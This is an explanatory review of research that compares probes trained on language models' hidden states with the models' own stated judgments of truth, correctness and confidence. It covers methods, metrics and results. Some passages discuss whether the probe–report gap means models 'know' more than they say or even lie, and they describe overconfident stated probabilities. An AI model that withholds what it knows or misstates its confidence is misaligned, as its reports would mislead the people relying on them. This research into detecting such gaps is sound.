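# Probes on hidden states compared with language models' own judgments of truth and correctness

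## What is compared when a probe beats the model's own judgment?

A large language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it reads or writes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these hidden states to predict a property of the text, here whether a statement is true or an answer correct. Studies from 2022 onward have often found that a probe separates truth from error better than the model does when asked directly, but the size of the advantage varies widely. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports that for GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, the probe was more accurate by less than one percentage point on one set of yes–no questions and by more than twenty on a set of factual claims.

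The probe–report gap is the amount by which a probe judges truth or correctness better than the model's stated judgment on the same items. Some researchers have read it as a sign that models "know" things they do not tell, or even that they lie, while others suspect a problem with the measurement. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models of roughly 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, because a probe needs the model's hidden states, and the companies behind the largest systems do not release them.

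### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, these lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it, and then a feed-forward part processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the token's list, so the list is a running total, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the residual stream. A hidden state, which some papers call a residual-stream activation, is the value of that running total for one token after one layer. To compare models of different sizes, researchers give a layer's depth as a percentage,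 so layer 14 of a 28-layer model is at 50%.

After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state of the final token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, its logit. A softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A language model writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. It produces statements about its own reliability the same way. When it writes "90%", nothing in this process ties the number to a measurement.

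### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers: instruments that take a reading at many places without disturbing what they measure. For a yes–no label such as "correct", the usual probe is a logistic regression,

p(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

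where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in it, and b shifts the cut-off. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe scores an answer by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

Training a probe requires a set of statements or answers with known labels. The researcher runs each one through the frozen model, records the hidden state at one layer and one token position, fits the probe's parameters w and b, and tests the probe on held-out items. The position might be the last token of the question, the last token of the answer, or the first token after the answer (the post-answer token, often a newline).

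Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained probes on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They took about 2,000 factual training questions and mostly used those the model answered correctly. The model's own answer was the correct example, and they sampled more answers until they got a wrong one to use as the incorrect example. They fitted a probe at every layer, chose the best layer using about 200 separate questions, and tested on about 1,700 more.

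*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that earlier results on the same 2.6-billion-parameter model were too high, partly because material from the same source question appeared in both the training and the test data.

If a probe succeeds on new items, the label is decodable at that layer, meaning that a linear classifier can recover it from the hidden states. This is a weaker fact than it sounds, because a label can be decodable even in an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small digit-recognition network before training, its random first layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. They also point out that a later layer can never contain more information about the input than an earlier one. Probes usually do better on later layers because the information there is easier for a linear classifier to use.

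### Five stand-ins for the model's judgment

The phrase "the model's own judgment" covers several measurements, which need different amounts of access to the model.

Of the model's own judgments, the output margin is the closest to the hidden states. If a prompt asks whether a conclusion follows and allows only YES or NO, the margin is the score of YES minus the score of NO. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) writes it as m = u · h_L, where h_L is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the unembedding weights of the two tokens. If the model must choose one of the two and takes the more likely, it writes YES exactly when m is positive. The margin is therefore, like a linear probe, a weighted sum of a hidden state with a cut-off. But its weights have to serve every YES and NO the model writes, its cut-off is fixed at zero, and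 it uses only the last layer. The researcher fits a probe's weights and cut-off to one task and may use whichever layer works best. Moving a cut-off never changes a ranking, so a probe that ranks answers better than the margin must have better weights or use a better layer or token.

Open questions have no pair of answer tokens whose scores can be subtracted, so researchers often use the answer log-probability, the sum of the logs of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. This measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording, so a correct answer in unusual words scores badly.

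P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured it in models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model doesn't have to generate any text, but it does process the answer a second time, with a new prompt, and this complicates the ordering by access. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that, within a single pass through the model, token probabilities cannot contain more information than the hidden states they are computed from. Because P(True) comes from a second pass, it could in principle outperform a probe on the first.

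Verbal confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. It can be collected through a chat window, but it is unreliable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with a penalty for errors. The three barely agreed. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.25, and the number and the pass decision correlated at −0.07. Gekhman and colleagues tried numerical scores on several scales and dropped them because they performed poorly.

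The least informative form of the model's judgment is a single YES or NO. A probe has an advantage over it from the output format alone, because a graded score can rank items that receive the same verdict.

These measurements can differ widely on the same model, as in a question Gekhman and colleagues chose as an illustration. They asked Gemma 2 9B "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW also makes an engine of that name. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Answer probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, with "BMW" far ahead of the other candidates at 0.76. P(True) ranked the right answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe therefore beat the model by five pairs if answer probability is taken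 as the model's judgment, or by three if P(True) is.

Papers disagree on which signals count as "internal". Gekhman and colleagues call token probabilities "external", because anyone with access to the output scores can see them. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, calls the same kind of signal "internal", in contrast to what the model states. Both papers report that the internal signal performs better, but they mean different signals. A probe that beats the model's verdict but only ties with the margin has found nothing that the output scores lacked. A probe that beats P(True) by a lot is much stronger evidence of information the model does not express.

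### Ranking and calibration

A signal can succeed or fail separately at ranking right answers above wrong ones and at giving scores that match how often the answers are right.

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is often summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups items into bins by score and averages the absolute difference between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with correct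 answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0, so lower is better.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. In one case it states 90% confidence in every answer, and in another it states 60%. A probe scores the right answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the wrong ones 0.65, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe orders 22 correctly. It makes two errors because the wrong answer at 0.65 scores higher than the right answers at 0.6 and 0.4.

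| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% every time | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| States 60% every time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Probe, every score halved | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers to trust. Halving the probe's scores would make it badly calibrated without changing how it ranks the answers. The probe's ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The table uses two bins of five answers each. Ten bins of equal width would give an ECE of about 0.23, because most answers would then be alone in a bin.

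Gekhman's Volvo question shows the same difference between ranking answers and classifying them with a cut-off. The probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs, but its highest score was 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all the answers, including the two right ones.

Real models behave like the constant forecaster. In Ferdous's study, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, named the dish in original and degraded photographs of food. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all nineteen conditions. On the most heavily downscaled images it was right 92% of the time, so a constant of about 0.9 looks well calibrated. On those images, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50, against 0.95 for the average probability of its answer tokens. These values are rough because they rest on eight errors in a hundred images, but the same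 pattern appears under several other kinds of degradation.

Ghosh and colleagues found the trade-off on a larger scale, in 842 questions where they had every signal. Judged by ECE alone, stated confidence was better than their probe (0.037 against 0.050, where lower is better), because it stayed close to the overall rate of correct answers. But the probe had higher resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards separating likely from unlikely successes (0.052 against 0.032). Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict whether repeated answers would agree, which is a stand-in for correctness.

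When a model is overconfident, which is the more familiar failure, a probe can also beat it on calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines an eight-billion-parameter model that predicts real events. Forecasts that the model stated at 0.93 were correct 70% of the time. A claim that a probe beats the model therefore needs to specify which of the model's signals it beat, and whether it did so on ranking, calibration, or both.

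### What could produce a gap

The interpretation that attracts most attention is that the hidden states contain a verdict the model can't report, meaning that the verdict can't shape what the model says when asked. On this account, the output layer reads the hidden states in a direction that misses the verdict. Villuri and colleagues reason that the probe should then do well while the margin stays near chance. Neither a new cut-off nor a better prompt should help, because both can only rearrange information the margin already carries. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a consistent finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction that predicts accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind verbal confidence.

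A stronger interpretation of the probe's advantage is that the model lies. Liu and colleagues looked for the pattern this would produce, cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, which they call "deception" without claiming intent. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, such cases were common on only one of three datasets. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure. On the other two datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, so the probe's higher average accuracy is a poor guide to which of the two is right on a particular answer.

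Perhaps the model could report the signal the probe finds if it were trained to. The usual comparison is uneven because the probe has trained on many labelled examples and the model answers without such training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question–answer pairs and then asked it directly, it beat the probe on two datasets by 6.9 and 4.0 points and lost on the third by 1.7. If the model can learn to report the signal, training should close the gap, and the improvement should carry over to subjects absent from the training data. The carry-over is essential because training can also teach a model something new. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and warned that such a model might be learning which questions are hard for anyone.

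The probe may also be reading a signal that the model never uses, meaning that changing the signal inside the model would leave its output unchanged. One clear example comes from outside the study of truth. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences from a random process whose underlying state they could only infer. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the ideal estimate of that state, but replacing the model's entire hidden state at the chosen point did not steer its predictions.

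On the last account, there is no hidden knowledge to explain. The model's output scores may already rank the answers well, but a badly placed cut-off makes its verdicts wrong, in which case moving the cut-off should correct them. Or the probe may rely on cues other than truth, such as the question's difficulty or the answer's wording, in which case a classifier that sees only the text should do about as well.

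Apart from that denial, these accounts are compatible with one another. A model may learn through training to report a signal that it cannot report today. A signal may also affect behaviour without being reportable, and even if a test finds no effect on the verdict, the signal may affect something else, such as whether the model declines to answer. Ghosh and colleagues report a possible example. Of 15,000 numerical confidence reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet on 26.8% of those same questions the model chose to pass when a wrong answer would lose it points. If it passed mostly on questions it would have got wrong, some signal was affecting its decisions but not its stated confidence, whereas random passes would just be noise from the change of prompt.

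## How big is the gap on factual questions?

One of the first reported gaps was small. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe that answered yes–no questions with 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the same models' own output scores. Later studies reported gaps of up to 40 percentage points, but they did not all measure the same thing, and much of the variation comes from how well each study elicited what the model could do.

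### The early claims

Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what hidden states contain without telling the probe which answers are right. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on a logical property of truth: of a statement and its negation, exactly one is true. They write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the model's hidden state for each version. They then subtract each group's average, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the word "Yes" or "No" itself. A linear probe turns the two hidden states into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

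L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The formula uses no labels, so CCS does not determine which end of its scale means "true", and the published accuracies use whichever interpretation gives the higher accuracy.

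The tests covered six models, including GPT-J and T5, and ten datasets. Most of the datasets tested whether a model could tell if a review was positive, what topic an article belonged to, or whether one sentence followed from another, rather than whether it knew facts in the ordinary sense. The averages exclude T0, which was trained on nine of the ten datasets. A logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7% accuracy, 16 points above the output scores.

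The models' score of 67.2% includes a correction. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues moved the cut-off until each answer came up half the time, which matched their balanced data. Without this step the models scored 62.8%, so the correction closed 4.4 of the 8.4 points between their uncorrected score and CCS.

The same study includes an early test of whether a model's hidden states can reveal correct answers when its outputs are wrong. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate them. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models kept their accuracy despite the prefix, so the result comes largely from one model. CCS also held up only on the hidden states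 of UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. On those of the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Correctly answered questions in the prefix had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered accuracy.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 plain factual statements, labelled true or false, on six topics such as cities, companies and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by giving an item a property that belongs to another, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't learn facts about the test topic. At the best layer, its accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83%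 for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing.

When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT-6.7b three or five labelled examples and asked it about a new statement, it was right 54% of the time. Comparing the probability of a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 56%, about 15 points below the probe. They did not run these baselines on LLaMA2-7b, so there is nothing to compare with the probe's 83% on that model. OPT-6.7b was also not trained to follow instructions, and without examples it never got beyond 52%. If a model cannot handle the question format, the gap will be large whatever its hidden states contain.

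*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* also tests the probability of the sentence itself as an alternative to its classifier, and reports that this probability depends heavily on wording. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and "The world is round and rotates" about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62 for truth.

The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labelled about 70% of them true, so its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, about 0.87, and accuracy on the rest rose to between 65% and 71%. A probe's cut-off can also be badly placed when the probe is used on a new kind of text.

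The 40-point gap comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which used LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each question comes with about three true and four false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. Li, Patel and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) at the last token of the answer. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

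The 40-point gap is the difference between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the answers the model generated, and these two tasks are not equally hard. The probe classifies existing answers as true or false, and calling every answer false would score about 56%. The model has to write an answer, and it fails whenever a popular misconception is the more likely continuation. Part of the gap therefore exists because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the probe and the model on identical items.

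Li and colleagues also tried to make use of what they had found. While the model wrote, they shifted the output of the 48 best heads at every token:

new output = old output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the spread of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. The score is the share of answers that were truthful multiplied by the share that were informative, because a model can be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The shift raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA-7B and from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. In LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, higher than the shift alone, and combining the two scored 51.4%.

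The shift also made answers more evasive. Vicuna, another instruction-trained version, became truthful in 88.6% of its answers, but its combined score was only 74.0%. The same shift, applied without adjustment to other benchmarks, raised multiple-choice accuracy by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU. Shifting hidden states in a "truthful" direction clearly changes the answers, but that alone does not prove that the model relies on this direction without the intervention. The probe's own weights classified best but steered less well than the difference between the averages, scoring 34.8% against 42.3%.

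### Probing the answer itself

These early studies took the hidden state at the end of the text. That suits a short statement, but a chat model usually puts its answer inside a longer sentence. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They define these "exact answer tokens" as the ones that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, and they used a language model to find them.

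They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, give free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. They marked each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the mark. The results below are AUROC values for the two instruction-tuned models. TriviaQA contains factual questions, Math contains arithmetic word problems, and Winobias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person when a gender stereotype suggests the wrong one. The logit column gives the best of four scores based on the mean or lowest token logit, and the P(True) column gives the better of two variants.

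| Model and dataset | Logits | P(True) | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Math | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Math | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The choice of token matters about as much as the choice between probe and output. On TriviaQA, a probe at Mistral's last token does worse than the logits, but a probe at the exact answer beats them by 0.10. The gap between probe and output is much smaller on factual questions than on Winobias, where the output scores are close to guessing. For Llama on TriviaQA, the gap is only 0.04. One of the two base models has no gap on TriviaQA, where the lowest token probability within the exact answer reached 0.82,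 the same as the best probe.

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether a probe trained on one dataset could detect errors in another. Burns and colleagues had found that CCS transferred well between tasks and inferred that models may have a general representation of truth. Most of Orgad and colleagues' probes also did better than chance on new datasets, but they did little better than the logits alone. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that call for similar skills, such as the three that require recalling facts. A probe trained on trivia may therefore be useful for other trivia, but it does not detect errors in general.

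They also used the probe to choose answers, sampling 30 for each question and taking the one the probe scored highest. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked the correct answer, Blaenavon. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The probe added almost nothing on questions the model already mostly got right.

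These gains depend on the model and the task. For the base version of Mistral 7B, choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, from 25% to 60% on Math and from 69% to 83% on Winobias. On TriviaQA, the only factual dataset in this test, the probe did not help. It got 62%, compared with 63% for greedy decoding and 65% for a majority vote among the 30 answers.

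Probes detect some kinds of error better than others. On TriviaQA, they reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions on which the model would give many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it would keep repeating the same wrong answer. This is what one would expect if the probes mostly detect hesitation. Relatedly, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model recalls knowledge, and *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a finding that errors from wrongly recalled facts look the same inside the model as correct answers.

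### Ranking the answers to one question

A probe can do well on a mixed set of answers without any information about which answer to a given question is right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 10 of 100 hard ones. A score that reacts only to the question, giving every easy one a high value and every hard one a low value, reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on the 200 answers. Yet it gives all candidate answers to the same question the same score, so it can never tell "Paris" from "Lyon". Gekhman and colleagues made this their reason for a different test. They count a model as knowing a fact to the extent that a score ranks the correct answers to a question above the incorrect ones, and they define

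K(q) = (1 / |Ω|) · Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

where Ω is the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã, and S is the score. The bracket counts 1 if the correct answer scores strictly higher and 0 otherwise, so K is the share of pairs in the right order. K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A stricter version, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if not.

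The definition of K depends on the score used, so a probe and the model's output can be compared on equal terms. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score (one based only on token probabilities), by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. These questions have many possible answers but usually only one right one, so a lucky guess is unlikely. For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more, and Qwen2.5 14B judged whether each was correct. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it by hand. They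 dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct.

The full scores for the Volvo B58 question show where each method loses some of the eight pairs.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
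| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every incorrect answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it gets three pairs right. The length-normalised version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that answers don't lose simply for being long. Here it moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and gets one fewer pair right. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three incorrect answers and "Volvo" above two. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group" at 0.980, which counts as a miss because the definition requires a strictly higher score. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. Every method would have ranked the candidates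 correctly if they had been only "Volvo" and "BMW engines". Gekhman and colleagues took so many answers from the model itself because its own mistakes are the hard cases.

The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%. If the best external score ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% advantage would mean that the probe ordered 70% correctly. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

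P(True) was the best external score every time. Llama's gap is so small because P(True) did much better there than the two versions of answer probability. When shown the correct answer, Llama can confirm much of what it fails to produce. The size of the gap therefore depends on which external scores a study includes. If Gekhman and colleagues had compared the probe only with answer probability, as a study of generated text might, Llama's gap would have looked much larger.

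Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, to avoid two problems that can make results misleading. Some researchers, including Azaria and Mitchell, use invented false statements. The model usually assigns these a low probability, so the probe may learn to detect likelihood. Others, including Orgad and colleagues, label the model's own answers as correct or incorrect. Most correct answers then come from questions the model can reliably answer and most incorrect ones from questions it can't, so the probe may learn to detect whether the model has learned about the subject at all. Gekhman and colleagues did not test how much difference their pairing makes.

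### Answers the model never gives

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. After Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one in some of these cases. In the clearest examples, which made up 7.2% of questions on average, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01 and the probe ordered every pair correctly. The Volvo question is not among them, because Gemma did sample a correct answer, "Volvo", perhaps because the word is in the question. But it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

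The 7.2% are the study's strongest sign that a model can contain information it does not generate. But P(True) can give a high score to an answer that the model never generates, as it did with "Volvo Buses".

Gekhman and colleagues then tried to use the hidden knowledge to improve the model's answers by having the probe choose among the 1,000 samples. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

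| Method of choosing | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

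The probe improves accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score, so it's unclear how much of this gain requires access to hidden states. Gemma, the model with the widest gap in K, gained least. A probe can rank most pairs correctly and still put a wrong answer first, which gets the question wrong. When the reference answer was always among the candidates, average accuracy rose to 32.0%, which shows how much accuracy the model loses by never proposing the right answer.

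Gekhman and colleagues did not test models above nine billion parameters because sampling and marking 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute. They note that one wrongly marked answer can change K* from 1 to 0 or back, and that their definition of knowledge ignores related facts, such as whether a model that knows the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. The definition also calls for averaging over different wordings of a question, but the experiments used only one wording.

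By definition, hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three, with one prompt for P(True). The measured gap could shrink with a better prompt or widen with a better probe.

The gap also depends on the prompt, as a more recent study of a different task shows. *Grounding Probes* (2026) had four models read answers written by other models and measured how well each could detect claims that a source document did not support. Probes on the models' hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, while asking the same models whether any part of the answer was unsupported gave 0.418 to 0.728. The lowest score is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5, and this suggests that the question or the method of reading the reply was poorly suited to the models. On a test of logical validity, Villuri and colleagues found that the output margin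 of an eight-billion-parameter model ranked almost as well as a probe.

### Facts that larger models fail to recall

Outside researchers cannot repeat the test of Gekhman and colleagues on the largest models because they don't have access to those models' hidden states. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question using only the models' behaviour. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a model has to name both the club where a band first played and the band that first played at that club.

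The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without reasoning first. When they could reason before answering, the failure rate fell to 11% or 12%. The gap is wider because one success is enough to show that a fact is encoded, while one failure in four questions makes it unknown. The models could usually pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list even when they could not produce it, much as P(True) beat answer probability in Llama. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of what seems accessible only through a model's internals may be knowledge that the right prompt would bring out.

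Another experiment supports this for the kind of question Gekhman and colleagues used. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from the same four relations and 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a harder factual benchmark. Each model answered with reasoning on and off, and up to 100 answers were sampled per question. In every test, the models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer with reasoning on, in some cases almost twice as likely.

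These questions need no chain of deductions, so reasoning must help in some other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the four relations rose from 45.7% to 55.4% even when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The extra tokens seem to give the model more room to compute, and related facts that it writes down while reasoning help further. A thousand wrong answers from a model that answers immediately therefore don't show that it can't find the right one. The experiment did not include probes, so it doesn't show whether the answers recovered by reasoning are the ones a probe would have ranked first.

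## How big is the gap for stated confidence?

On open models, a probe usually has a much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence, but it does not always rank answers better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they gave to their answers, often with half the ECE. It could not compare stated confidence with probes because these models are closed.

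### Forecasts and factual questions

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports the clearest case of a probe beating stated confidence on calibration but not on ranking. It studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict real events. The model reads a question with retrieved news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. On 302 test questions with ten attempts each, the probe and the stated probability ranked the attempts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. The stated probabilities were about right below 0.5 and too high above it. For example, forecasts that the model put at 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

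Both signals rank the forecasts equally well, so a fixed correction that lowered the high stated probabilities might have removed most of this gap. The comparison used no such correction.

The gap also depends on the kind of probe, because a probe has to combine the hidden states of the many tokens in a chain of reasoning into one score. Probes that used a learned weighted average ranked well but were overconfident. A covariance probe, which measures how features of the hidden states vary together across tokens, ranked equally well and was much better calibrated. The researchers seem to have picked this design and its layer using the same 302 questions they report, which would make the result look better than it is. On questions from two other news sources, the probe's lead in ECE was smaller, at 0.064 against 0.089 for sports news and 0.140 against 0.178 for Al Jazeera.

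Eternis had trained its model to forecast, which may be why the model's stated probability ranked so well. When the researchers repeated the test on two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probe led in ranking too.

A probe also beat stated confidence on factual questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of questions. They trained a linear probe only on TriviaQA, using the last token before the answer, after the reasoning. The probe had better ECE, AUROC and Brier scores than stated confidence for every model and question set. The table shows some of these results beside the forecasting ones.

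| Model and questions | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |
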